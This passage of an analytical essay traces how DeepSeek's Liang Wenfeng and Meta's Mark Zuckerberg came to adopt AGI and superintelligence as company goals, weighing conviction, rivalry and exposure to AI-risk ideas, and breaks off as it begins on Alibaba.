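| May 2024 | Released V2, a language model with a new internal design | A company aiming at AGI has to study new designs |
| June 2026 | Closed its first outside funding round | Research comes before products |

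Fire-Flyer 2 apparently grew in stages, since it held about 5,000 A100s in 2022. It was still very unusual for a hedge fund to own such a cluster. Yu cites a Chinese business magazine's estimate that no more than five companies in the country had over 10,000 such processors in 2023. All but the hedge fund were large technology firms.

Liang said in the 2023 interview that ChatGPT shocked outsiders, but that for insiders the shock had come in 2012, the year of AlexNet, the image-recognition network from Hinton's group. Techniques had kept changing since then, he said, but progress always depended on models, data and computing power. He said the direction became clear with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. When High-Flyer invested in Fire-Flyer 2 in 2021, most people still couldn't understand why.

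Fire-Flyer 1 came before GPT-3, so GPT-3 can't have started Liang's interest in large computers. But High-Flyer went from about 1,000 cards to 10,000 only after GPT-3, and Liang connects the two. He was building up computing power before ChatGPT set off the AI race, but he was already following OpenAI's research.

### Were the chips for trading?

High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, meaning it uses computer models to decide what to buy and sell. Ma (2025) notes in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* that the fund used AI to predict market trends. A skeptic could object to Liang's account that he bought the chips for trading and found a more ambitious use for them later.

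Yu put this to him. Liang answered that a few cards would have been enough if High-Flyer had only been investing, and that it had done a lot of research outside investing. But the research he described was mostly about finance. He wanted to know whether a single approach could describe the whole financial market, whether there was a more concise way to express it, and whether the approach would work more widely. This research was driven more by curiosity than picking stocks is, but it's a long way from human-level AI. Liang was probably also exaggerating about "a few cards", because by 2021 all of High-Flyer's strategies used AI.

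The magazine's estimate gives Liang some independent support. High-Flyer was one of China's four leading quantitative funds, and the only one Yu mentions as owning 10,000 processors. Its competitors could evidently trade with far fewer.

The design of the cluster is better evidence. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), which Liang co-authored, describes it in detail. A very large language model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers split it across many, which then have to exchange results constantly. GPT-3 takes up close to a terabyte of memory, and each of High-Flyer's machines had 320 gigabytes, split evenly across eight chips, so a model of that size would have filled three or four machines. Each machine had a single network card, while Nvidia's own eight-chip machine had nine, as well as fast direct links among all its chips.

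High-Flyer did without these and paid about 60% of the price for 83% of the speed on basic calculations. This was good value for training the models most researchers were using, such as image-recognition networks, which had fewer than a billion parameters. An and colleagues give that as the reason for the choice and say the cheaper cards were sufficient in 2021. High-Flyer had left room to connect the cards in pairs, and did so once large language models arrived.

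The cluster was therefore a cheap and very large machine for deep learning in general, with some provision for bigger models. Liang's remarks about GPT-3, read alone, might suggest that it was built to match that model. The paper dates from after ChatGPT, but it explains how engineers saved money on network cards, and they had little reason to play down their founder's foresight.

High-Flyer's trading troubles could explain why Liang started an AI company, but they would be a strange reason to choose AGI, for which he said he could find no commercial case. High-Flyer apologised to investors for losses at the end of 2021, and its assets shrank by more than a third from a peak of over $12 billion. The Edge Singapore reports that Liang was laying the groundwork for DeepSeek during this crisis. Perhaps he wanted a second business, or work for chips that a smaller fund no longer needed, though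 the fund could have rented the chips out if it just wanted its money back.

On balance, trading explains only some of High-Flyer's hardware. The rest was for AI research that the fund didn't strictly need. WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* likewise traces DeepSeek to a deep-learning research branch of the fund. It's harder to tell whether anyone there was thinking about AGI before ChatGPT.

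### The reasons Liang gave in 2023

Liang told Yu in May 2023, "We're going to do AGI." He said large language models were probably a necessary step toward AGI and already showed early signs of it, so DeepSeek would begin there and add vision later. Many of High-Flyer's original team had worked on AI, he said, and had tried many fields before succeeding in finance. For them AGI was "a question of how, not why," because it was probably one of the hardest things they could do next.

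He offered a theory when asked why the company would do research instead of building applications. He said that human intelligence may essentially be language, and that people who believe they are thinking are really weaving language in their heads. If so, a system that masters language could come to think as people do, and a human-like AGI could come out of a language model. Finding out whether such conjectures were true excited him most.

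This theory can't have been his reason for buying the first cards in 2015, when High-Flyer was using them for other things. It makes more sense as an interpretation of GPT-3 and its successors. By July 2024 he was less committed to it, and natural language had become one of three bets, alongside mathematics and code, and multimodality (working with images and sound as well as text). In 2026 he put most weight on a different problem, how to make models keep learning. He kept the goal of AGI through these changes, so he probably didn't get it from the theory.

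Liang said he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for the research, because basic research has a very low return on investment. Venture capitalists had been wary because they wanted products soon and would eventually need to sell their stakes. High-Flyer would pay for the work from its research budget, and could redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity every year. Liang compared buying the chips to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people at home who are eager to play.

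Liang had good reason to talk about curiosity, because he wanted to hire researchers and stories about it attract curious applicants. In the same interview, he said that DeepSeek still needed more people and that he was looking for passion and solid basic skills. He was also speaking in 2023, when nearly everyone told the history of AI as a line from AlexNet through GPT-3 to ChatGPT, so it's not surprising that he remembered those events as turning points. A 2020 memo about GPT-3 would be much stronger evidence of what he thought in 2020.

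Liang's less flattering remarks are easier to believe. He volunteered that hiring began at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular, and said that DeepSeek would replicate GPT-4 while studying its mysteries. The company's first general language model, released in November 2023, did essentially copy the design of Meta's freely available Llama, and its own designs came later. Liang's ambition was years old and had already led him to build a hedge fund and a large computer, but he didn't assemble a team to build large language models until OpenAI had shown what such models could do.

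Liang also cited OpenAI as an example of patience. He said its early investors hadn't thought about returns and had put in money because they wanted to, and that OpenAI had spent a lot before its breakthrough. He may not have known why those investors were so patient. Musk, one of the first, gave partly because he feared what Google would do with AGI, a motive Liang's account leaves out. OpenAI's example may have influenced Liang without his taking up the ideas about AI risk that had helped create it.

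Yu also put the label explanation more bluntly, asking whether a fund that talked so much about AI was just trying to draw attention to its other business. Liang replied that the fund was no longer raising much new money from the public. A stronger answer is that he had already spent over a billion yuan.

### Research before products

In the July 2024 interview, Liang contrasted DeepSeek with most Chinese companies, which took Llama's design and built applications on it. He thought this reasonable for companies that wanted applications. "But our destination is AGI," he said, and that required new designs that got more ability out of limited resources. He estimated that the best Chinese models needed twice as much computing as the best foreign ones because of weaker design and training methods, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently, making a fourfold gap.

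DeepSeek's V2 model used a new form of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the words before it, that needed only 5–13% of the usual memory. A young researcher thought of it after reviewing how attention had developed, and a team then spent months getting it to work. Liang said that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas and that most were recent graduates and doctoral students. The research suggests that DeepSeek's interest in AGI went beyond using the word, but it doesn't by itself prove that AGI was the motive. More efficient models also cost less to provide to customers, and US restrictions on advanced chips gave every Chinese developer a reason to use less computing power.

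By then Liang also had a more competitive reason. He argued that China had spent thirty years using other people's inventions and should start contributing its own. When ChatGPT came out, Chinese investors and large companies thought China was too far behind to catch up, so they turned to applications. Liang attributed this to a lack of confidence.

Liang wanted to improve China's standing in technology. This is a kind of rivalry, but High-Flyer, unlike Google, had no search engine, cloud service or advertising business for a chatbot to ruin. It sold investment products and could have ignored ChatGPT with little harm to its business. Liang hardly mentioned China's standing in the 2023 interview, so it may have become more important to him as DeepSeek became famous, or he may have thought it was what people wanted to hear from a Chinese founder.

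Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes. He had no plans to raise money, and saw the ban on exports of advanced chips as the obstacle.

### The "main quest"

Two years later he did raise money, and the transcript of his meeting with the investors is the fullest account of what he wants. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that Bloomberg hadn't verified the transcript, but also that Liang was so frustrated by online accounts of his remarks that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round. He would have had less reason to do that if somebody had made the remarks up. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* (Jiang and Chen), which covered the meeting in June, before the leak, separately supports the transcript's central point. It cites a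 source who said that DeepSeek wanted to do anything that would make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else.

Liang called the pursuit of AGI DeepSeek's "main quest", according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which analyses the leaked minutes. The quest includes work on general-purpose intelligence, agents that carry out tasks for users, and the step-by-step reasoning that models write out before they answer. It excludes world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will behave. Liang considers them irrelevant to higher levels of intelligence. He expects AI to end up in robots, but thinks self-improving AI systems will work out how to do that.

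Liang wants models that keep learning as they work, an ability he thinks is missing today. Companies train current models on huge collections of text and on examples that people have labelled, and the models then stop acquiring knowledge in any lasting way. An AI agent mostly doesn't get better at its job every week, as a new employee does. In excerpts from the transcript translated by The Low Down, a business newsletter, Liang says this problem may need many different techniques. He admits that nobody, including DeepSeek, has found a method that really works.

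He would solve it before anything else because it would speed up all the rest. DeepSeek wants each model to be useful to its own researchers first, so that they can build the next one faster. In Liang's view, general intelligence should follow easily once models can learn continually, whereas building it by hand is "tiring and bitter". He doesn't expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, but thinks progress could accelerate as AI does more of the research. He also doesn't think AI is limited to what humans know, and gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which played a move no human had ever seen.

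Continual learning is the most distinctive part of DeepSeek's pursuit of AGI, but it takes the fewest resources. Liang told the investors that the research uses very few chips and nobody's full time, and compared it to a lucky dip, in which anyone can put a hand in. Much of the work that takes more resources is an effort to catch up with American companies. Half of the core researchers were labelling data, because OpenAI and Anthropic had started earlier and had more of it.

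DeepSeek's neglect of its products is better evidence that Liang means what he says. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026) relays a report that he is not focused on competing for consumer traffic or business revenue. He told the investors that DeepSeek had deliberately left many of its products unimproved. In 2025 it considered shutting down its consumer services, but kept them because the users were loyal. He treats the chatbot's false answers as a product problem to be fixed at some point, and agents for finance or medicine can wait too. But he wants a coding agent soon because it can do so many things.

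DeepSeek's focus on AGI costs it revenue. According to ChinaTalk, the company calculated in February 2025 that paid access to its R1 model could bring in about $562,000 a day, with a profit of more than five times the running cost. A company that wanted to maximize that income would have improved its products. But Liang no longer says that there's no commercial case. "We want it all," he said. He told investors that he hoped for a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026 and that DeepSeek might be close to a net profit. If technical progress stopped, the company could live on selling access to its models.

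ChainCatcher reports that DeepSeek had mostly settled who its investors would be before the meeting, so Liang had less need to charm them than founders usually do when raising money. He seems to have been warning them that he would let products languish.

### Taking outside money

High-Flyer paid for everything at DeepSeek until 2026. That April, The Information reported, citing five people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek was seeking outside capital for the first time to compete better in the costly development of leading models. In 2024 Liang had said that money was never the problem and that more investment didn't necessarily produce more innovation. He may still have believed that more money wouldn't necessarily produce more ideas, but competitors were raising the price of computing.

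The round raised about 50 billion yuan, or $7 billion, from investors including the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a national fund for the AI industry. Jiang and Chen report that Liang himself put in around 20 billion yuan, which let him keep control of the company's direction. He seems to have put in the money for the sake of a cause, but it was also a good investment. Fan and Li put his fortune at $36 billion after the round, more than double what it had been, which made him the richest founder of any AI model company.

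The suspended round eventually went ahead on a larger scale. In October DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion from investors including some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Its later statements about AGI will be harder to interpret, because it will have outside shareholders to satisfy and a government that wants a national champion.

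### Which explanation fits

Conviction best explains why DeepSeek made AGI its goal. Liang had spent heavily on AI research before ChatGPT, had no business that ChatGPT threatened, and funded DeepSeek for three years without outside investors, so AGI is unlikely to be just a label.

The evidence is fairly strong that he wanted to do ambitious AI research for its own sake. The evidence that he wanted AGI in particular before 2023 is only moderate, because his earliest public statement of that goal came less than five months after ChatGPT's release.

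Rivalry explains when DeepSeek began pursuing AGI better than it explains why. OpenAI's success prompted the hiring and gave DeepSeek an example to copy, and by 2026 competition was influencing the size of its budget. If ChatGPT had failed, Liang would probably have kept experimenting with his cluster, but he might not have started a company to build language models in 2023.

The inheritance explanation also partly applies, though indirectly. Liang drew on GPT-3 and on AlphaGo, which gave him an example of a machine going beyond human knowledge. Both came from laboratories founded partly out of worry about AI, but Liang could learn from them without sharing that worry or knowing about it. He might have reached a similar view from AlexNet alone, which had nothing to do with such worries, but he says GPT-3 made the direction clear.

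It is harder to judge whether Liang was directly exposed to writing on AI risk. He names no writer on the subject in either interview, and the dangers of AGI never came up in the investor meeting, according to ChinaTalk. The V2 team also had no returnees from overseas, so there were fewer people who might have brought the ideas from an American laboratory. But the interviewers asked about money, hiring and competition, so Liang's silence proves little. A High-Flyer document from before November 2022 that discussed AGI would be better evidence than another interview, especially if it listed the books and papers its writers had been reading.

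## How Meta moved from AGI in 2024 to superintelligence in 2025

It is unclear whether Liang had read about AI risk before he announced AGI as DeepSeek's goal. Mark Zuckerberg had certainly heard the arguments, because Musk put them to him over dinner in 2014 and the two later quarrelled about them in public. Unlike Liang, Zuckerberg also ran a large consumer business that a rival's chatbot could damage. If the warnings gave Zuckerberg the ambition, he should have changed his mind after contact with people who believed them, whereas competition should have changed it after ChatGPT and Meta's own setbacks.

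Zuckerberg has often explained Meta's move to superintelligence, but not always in the same way. Part of the best-known account of 2025 comes from interviews that he and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave in October 2026 while promoting a new product. Some of what Zuckerberg said in 2025 was quite different.

### General intelligence, January 2024

On 18 January 2024, Zuckerberg announced in an Instagram video that Meta was merging FAIR, its long-standing research lab, with a newer team that made products such as chatbots with celebrity personas. He said that "the next generation of services requires building full general intelligence" (Kahn 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*), and that assistants for creators and businesses would need advances in reasoning, planning, coding and memory.

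In an interview with The Verge the same day, reprinted in the Zimbabwe Independent as *Mark Zuckerberg’s new goal is creating artificial general intelligence*, Zuckerberg repeated that Meta's products required general intelligence. He added that this was important to convey because many of "the best researchers want to work on the more ambitious problems".

Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta's products gave it a reason to build general intelligence, and that hiring gave him a reason to announce the goal. An AFP report in Manila Bulletin, *Meta joins rivals in pursuit of human-level AI* (2024), conflated the two and said he had adopted the goal largely to attract engineers. His remark about hiring was still unusually frank, and it more or less confirmed the rivalry explanation's premise about hiring.

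The announcement reversed what Meta's executives had been saying. Jerome Pesenti, its vice-president for AI until the summer of 2022, had dismissed AGI as "technobabble" that distracted from more concrete problems. According to Kahn, AGI had never been the company's main concern. The product teams wanted AI for specific tasks, such as tagging friends in photos, recommending posts and finding fake accounts. Kahn paraphrases Zuckerberg's new message to researchers as "We don't think it's technobabble anymore, please come and work for us."

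ChatGPT came out a few months after Pesenti left. Meta set up its generative AI group in 2023, and its merger of January 2024 resembled one Google had made the year before, when Google was also trying to catch up with OpenAI. Zuckerberg said Meta would have about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024. Kahn thinks this statement was also aimed at researchers, since people who train large models want to work at companies that have the chips.

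Meta's chips suggest that the announcement was more than a label. Industry analysts estimated that Meta had already received 150,000 H100s in 2023, as many as Microsoft and at least three times as many as any other customer. But companies can also use such chips to recommend videos, so having them doesn't show that Meta was set on AGI in particular.

Zuckerberg had no timeline for AGI and no short definition of it. He told The Verge that people could quibble over whether general intelligence meant human level, a bit more, or "some far-future super intelligence", but the important part to him was its breadth. Fortune (2024) reported that two weeks later, on the day Meta announced its first dividend, he described AGI as more than a far-off science project and tied it to the company's products. Liang, by contrast, had a theory of how a machine might come to think but could find no commercial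 reason to build such a machine.

### Llama 4 and Alexandr Wang, spring 2025

Meta's Llama models did well in 2023 and 2024, partly because anyone could download them. Llama 4, released in April 2025, went badly. Critics complained of a rushed launch and suspected that Meta had inflated the test scores, which it denied. Eleven of the 14 original Llama researchers had left for competitors. By then Meta had lost its lead in freely available models to Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, according to TIME's *Former Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang on AI’s Potential and Its ‘Deficiencies’*. Meta was therefore under pressure from DeepSeek, another late adopter of the AGI goal, as well as from OpenAI.

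Zuckerberg was calm about this in public. In *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview from the end of that April, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why Llama 4 ranked so low on a popular leaderboard. He said he was "pretty happy" with the first releases. Companies could easily game such tests, he said, and Meta cared more about whether people liked using its assistant. He added that models that reason at length before answering were good at mathematics and code, but that most consumers wouldn't wait half a minute for a reply.

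Zuckerberg now gives a different account. He told John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, on a podcast that Llama 4 had left Meta dissatisfied with its progress and that he had been ready to rebuild the team. Witman (2026) recounts the conversation in *A 44-minute call and a memo*. Shortly after Llama 4 launched in April 2025, Zuckerberg sent a WhatsApp message to Wang, who ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. They talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position.

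The later version is more believable because it is less flattering to Zuckerberg and largely matches what people close to the negotiations said at the time. Goldman and Garfinkle (2025) report in *Inside the rise of Alexandr Wang and Meta's $14 billion bet* that Zuckerberg was growing frustrated at Meta's struggle to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that from April he invited Wang to his houses in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto. Zuckerberg was probably already looking for someone to replace Meta's approach to building Llama 4 when he told Patel he was happy with the model.

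Zuckerberg remembers Wang advising in his memo that Meta needed a small number of exceptionally good people and had to be willing to start from scratch. At least as he tells it, the memo was a plan for catching up. Neither piece of advice is about what the company should aim for.

Wang at first resisted joining Meta, and wanted any deal to pay Scale's investors. During May, a proposed investment of $5 billion grew to $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, in non-voting shares. O'Brien (2025) reported the deal on 13 June in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, and said that Wang would join a "superintelligence" team. Meta also held talks with Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and with Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, but both turned Meta down. Zuckerberg presumably wanted talent rather than Sutskever's ideas about AI risk, since a search company would have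 been a poor substitute for those ideas.

At the end of June 2025, Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo to staff, which Fortune published in full. He wrote that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight", that it would begin a new era for humanity, and that he would do what it took for Meta to lead the way. His aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone". The new organisation took in FAIR and the Llama teams, along with a new laboratory that would try "to get to the frontier in the next year or so", an admission, two months after the interview with Patel, that Meta was behind.

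In the memo, Zuckerberg argued that Meta was well placed to build superintelligence because it had a business that could pay for more computing than smaller laboratories could afford, long experience with products for billions of people, and a lead in AI glasses. He gave hardly any reason for wanting to build it. He went a little further in a video at the end of July, where he spoke of "glimpses of AI systems improving themselves" (Fortune, 2025).

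AI companies were increasingly using the pursuit of superintelligence to attract talent, according to Goldman (2025) in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*, published before the deal closed. Meta was reportedly offering researchers packages worth seven to nine figures, but an investor had heard of three candidates who chose OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta had already used AGI as a recruiting pitch in 2024, when it was a bold goal for an advertising company to announce. By 2025 AGI no longer set a company apart, so Meta may have adopted superintelligence simply to offer recruits a more ambitious goal.

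### The money and the essay, 2026

Meta's capital spending rose from $28 billion in 2023 to $72.2 billion in 2025, and the company expected to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion in 2026. Not all of that is for superintelligence, since Meta also needs data centres to run its apps and place advertisements. But Meta would not plan to spend nearly five times as much as it did in 2023 if superintelligence were only a slogan.

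Zuckerberg and Wang say they committed the money before they knew whether their models would work. In the *Muse Wonder* transcript of the Collison podcast, Cheeky Pint (2026), Zuckerberg recalls discussing a cheque for "$100 billion, $200 billion" at the end of 2025 and asking Wang whether he was sure. According to Witman, Wang adds that Meta's finance chief took him aside many times to warn him that failure would be very bad. They told these stories after the models had come out and the investment seemed to be succeeding. Investors' discomfort is better documented, because they reacted badly each time Meta raised its spending forecast.

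Most chief executives would struggle to keep spending like this against their shareholders' wishes. Zuckerberg controls Meta, and he wrote in his founding memo that the company's structure lets it act with "vastly greater conviction and boldness". That structure also lets him act on a fear of falling behind. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were spending heavily over the same period, so the size of Meta's budget can't show whether conviction or fear was the motive.

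Meta released Muse, an agent that carries out personal tasks, in September 2026. In October it released Muse Wonder, the new laboratory's first model that Meta considers equal to the best. In an interview published in Chinese in Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), Wang says that early in the year most of the industry thought coding agents were the only product that mattered, because Anthropic was doing so well with them. Wang and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub who had joined Meta with him, had been experimenting with an agent called OpenClaw and decided that ordinary people would want one too. Fewer than 200 people then spent seven months making Muse reliable, using a list of more than a hundred things that a good personal agent should do.

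Rivalry thus seems to have affected the goal and the budget more than the product. If Zuckerberg had only wanted to copy the leader, he would have had this team build coding agents for other companies. But Muse also makes Meta's use of "superintelligence" look partly like a label, because its agents provide useful services that a good human assistant or coach could also provide. Wang's agent buys him obscure teas from Taiwan and Japan, and Zuckerberg's watches him practise martial arts and gives advice between rounds.

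Zuckerberg made his case for superintelligence the same year in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which argues that each person should have a superintelligence to direct. Much of his case rests on the claim that there is no single objective answer to what makes a good life. If so, neither a superintelligent machine nor a small group of experts in charge of one could decide well for everybody. He adds that major advances often come from outsiders, such as the Wright brothers in their bicycle shop, and that trusting an absolute power to be benevolent has not turned out well in the past. He therefore wants a balance of power, and rejects the idea that AI is too dangerous for anyone but a few institutions to hold.

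OpenAI's founders had used part of this argument against Google and DeepMind, but they had also feared that people would lose control of AI. Zuckerberg largely left out that fear and kept the worry about concentrated power. He could have taken the argument from OpenAI, but he had little need to, because Meta's business could have led him to the same conclusion. Its apps reach about 3.5 billion people a day, so the company would benefit if everybody had a personal superintelligence.

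The argument also has a gap, because giving many people access would still leave a few companies in control of the technology. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power. People would direct their own agents, but Meta would still own the machines and set the rules of the auction. Someone who downloaded a Llama model had more independence than these users would.

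### How AI-risk ideas could have reached Meta

At the dinner in 2014, Musk told Zuckerberg's group, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, recalled in Metz's report. A few weeks later, Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top researchers who could work on self-driving cars at Tesla, which may have made it hard for the group to believe his warning.

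Zuckerberg's argument with Musk over AI risk became public in July 2017. In a live video, Zuckerberg said that he didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and that panic could delay self-driving cars and better health care. Musk replied on Twitter that he had discussed this with Zuckerberg, whose "understanding of the subject is limited." Zuckerberg held to his view in a post the same day, praising the progress of deep learning and the good it could do in medicine and transport (Vanian, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*).

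When Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg disagreed over the dangers of AI in 2017, neither was asking whether Facebook should build AGI. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence* (2017) describes Facebook's AI researchers as working on programs that recognised voices and faces. Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, had by then argued to Zuckerberg at length that AI was dangerous, and Zuckerberg did not make AGI his company's goal for more than six years afterwards.

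AI risk came up repeatedly in Mark Zuckerberg's interviews. His 2023 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast has segments on existential risk and on when AGI might arrive. His 2024 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast covers biological weapons and the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI able to do AI research would improve itself faster and faster. Writers on AI risk have emphasized this idea, but the mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965, long before there was an AI safety community.

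Patel raised the subject again in April 2025, saying that people at rival laboratories believed whoever automated AI research first would reach superintelligence first. Zuckerberg found this "pretty compelling" and said it was one reason Meta was building a coding agent to speed up work on Llama. But he doubted that the change would be sudden, because companies would still have to get permits, find electricity and put up buildings. He gave the example of Meta's advertising team, which had tried to automate its experiments and found that its staff already had more good ideas than it had computers or users to test them on.

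This is an unusually clear case of second-hand exposure. AI-risk writers had spread a theory that reached Zuckerberg as a description of his competitors' plans, and he took it as a reason to work on the same thing.

### What Wang brought with him

Wang had direct contact with the AI safety community. In March 2025, about a month before Zuckerberg's call, he published *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. According to the paper, superintelligent AI "would amount to the most precarious technological development since the nuclear bomb", a line TIME quotes.

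*Superintelligence Strategy* deals with loss of control, but mostly as a problem between states. Its central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which works roughly as nuclear deterrence did. A country would be discouraged from trying to dominate others through AI if it knew they could sabotage its project, for instance with a cyberattack. The paper contrasts this approach with calls to seize a monopoly through superintelligence, and with the idea that a small group might use advanced AI to take a drastic step, such as destroying the world's AI chips, before anyone lost control of a superintelligence.

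Wang was therefore familiar with the warnings and had put his name to a version of them, but he seems to have won Zuckerberg over with an argument for welcoming superintelligence. In the Huxiu interview, he says he told Zuckerberg before the Scale deal that Meta would be in a special position if AGI or superintelligence arrived, and could be one of the big winners. He argued that AI would take over what people have to do and leave them free for what they want to do, such as following their friends and hobbies, which is what they use Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook for.

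The interview is from October 2026, and Wang may have left out some less optimistic conversations. In November he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity controlling "fully unconstrained" self-improvement, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). But nothing either man has said about the spring of 2025 suggests fear of AI was part of the pitch.

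Wang also came to Meta with a second rivalry in mind, the one between America and China, which he had talked about more in public. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and that Wang had warned Congress about Chinese spending on AI. He had something to gain from the argument, though he may well have believed it.

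Wang could also have picked up AI-risk ideas through a friendship with Sam Altman, but their documented ties are professional. Scale went through Y Combinator in the summer of 2016, when Altman ran it, and OpenAI later became a customer. In 2019 Scale worked with the OpenAI team that later founded Anthropic on some of the earliest experiments in training language models with human feedback. Wang had evidently worked with safety-minded researchers for years, but as a supplier. Goldman and Garfinkle also report that when OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Wang and Friedman were each sounded out about serving as interim chief executive, and both declined.

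The researchers Meta hired came too late to have suggested the goal, because Zuckerberg had already decided what he wanted them to build. His founding memo lists eleven of them. Seven had come from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic, and the eleventh was a former Google engineer who had worked at a voice-AI startup. Zuckerberg credits them with models and features, such as GPT-4o's voice mode and the reasoning in Gemini 2.5. The recruit from Anthropic had worked on inference, which means running finished models efficiently, and had previously spent eleven years at Meta. The recruits brought knowledge from laboratories with founders worried about AI risk, and perhaps some brought those worries too.

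### Where the word came from

Zuckerberg used the word "superintelligence" before any of these people worked for him, but he used it in different ways.

| Date | How Zuckerberg used the word | Who was advising him |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | One possible meaning of general intelligence, in the "far future" | Scale supplied data; Wang and Friedman had no known role in the decision |
| April 2025 | Interchangeable with general intelligence: "whatever you call it" | Friedman, through an advisory group; Wang, informally |
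| June 2025 | The name of a laboratory, and something each person would have | Wang and Friedman, who led the laboratory |
| 2026 | Something that people would be able to use "in the next few years" | Wang and Friedman |

Meta's leaders had known the word long before 2025. Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, three months before the dinner. LeCun was at the Asilomar meeting in January 2017, where eight members of a nine-person panel said superintelligence was possible and the ninth, Musk, jokingly disagreed. By 2025 OpenAI's leaders had written about governing superintelligence, and Sutskever had named a company after it.

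Wang probably had something to do with "superintelligence" going from a passing remark to the name of a laboratory. He had just published a paper with the word in its title, and he says that he and Friedman helped write Zuckerberg's statement on personal superintelligence that summer. The word "personal" changed Bostrom's idea. Bostrom was writing about machines that people might be unable to direct, whereas Zuckerberg promises one to every user and uses his own to plan recipes to bake with his daughter.

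### LeCun's laboratory

Meta might have adopted AGI as a goal on its own, through FAIR. Zuckerberg hired LeCun to start the laboratory in 2013, two years before OpenAI existed. LeCun thought machines might reach human-level intelligence one day, though he believed it was a long way off. He didn't get this ambition from people who feared AI, whom he had spent years arguing with.

LeCun called the goal "advanced machine intelligence", and in April 2025 he told Goldman it was ambitious and long-term. He avoided the term AGI, and FAIR never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence. FAIR did important work on translation, image recognition and learning from unlabelled data, and built a program that could beat top players at the strategy game Diplomacy. LeCun's aim was sincere enough, but it was the research laboratory's aim, and Meta as a company mainly wanted AI for its feeds and advertisements.

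LeCun, FAIR's founder, also doubted that the large language models Zuckerberg bet on would ever lead to human-level intelligence. In 2024 Zuckerberg moved FAIR closer to the product teams, and in 2025 he put it under Wang, who had always stressed that he was not a researcher. If Meta's new ambition had come from FAIR's old one, Zuckerberg would more likely have put LeCun in charge of it. FAIR gave Meta people and a scientific reputation, and it may have made general intelligence seem a less outlandish goal, but the company's plan went against LeCun's views.

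### Rivalry and exposure together

From 2013 to 2022, Meta had nearly everything that might lead a company to pursue AGI: money, chips, a famous laboratory whose head believed in human-level AI, and leaders who had heard Musk's warnings in person. It didn't adopt the goal, and its vice-president for AI mocked the idea. In 2024, little more than a year after ChatGPT came out, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would build general intelligence. In 2025, less than three months after Llama 4's disappointing release, he founded a laboratory for superintelligence. Both times he was trying to hire researchers away from competitors, and he said so in 2024.

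Rivalry explains this timing much better than contact with AI-risk thinking does. Zuckerberg heard the warnings for years, rejected them, and later took up the goal for other reasons. Wang fits this explanation slightly less well, because he accepted some of the warnings and still went to Meta to build superintelligence. But he arrived seventeen months after Zuckerberg had committed the company to general intelligence.

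Meta inherited some of its ambition from the competitors it was trying to catch up with, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. It hired their staff, and Zuckerberg learned from an interviewer that such laboratories expected AI to start improving itself. Without them he would have had no ChatGPT to respond to and fewer people to hire. His conviction may also have grown, since he has kept raising Meta's spending despite resistance from investors, and by 2026 he was writing about superintelligence as only a few years away. He probably believes this now, though there is very little sign that he did before November 2022.

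## How Alibaba and other Chinese developers took up the goal

Zuckerberg knew people who had publicly warned about advanced AI, such as Musk and Alexandr Wang, while Chinese executives had fewer such people around them. The writer Afra Wang remarks in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025) that China has no public figure like Yudkowsky or the AI-risk funder Jaan Tallinn. Some prominent people in China have spoken about existential risk, but the AI safety community's ideas have had far fewer advocates there. Chinese companies therefore offer some evidence of whether AGI catches on as a goal where those advocates are scarce.

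### Eddie Wu's route to superintelligence

On 24 September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, devoted a keynote speech to superintelligence at the annual Hangzhou conference of the company's cloud-computing business. Wu, who rarely speaks in public, co-founded Alibaba and ran its advertising platform from 2004 to 2011. Afra Wang writes that no major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence before.

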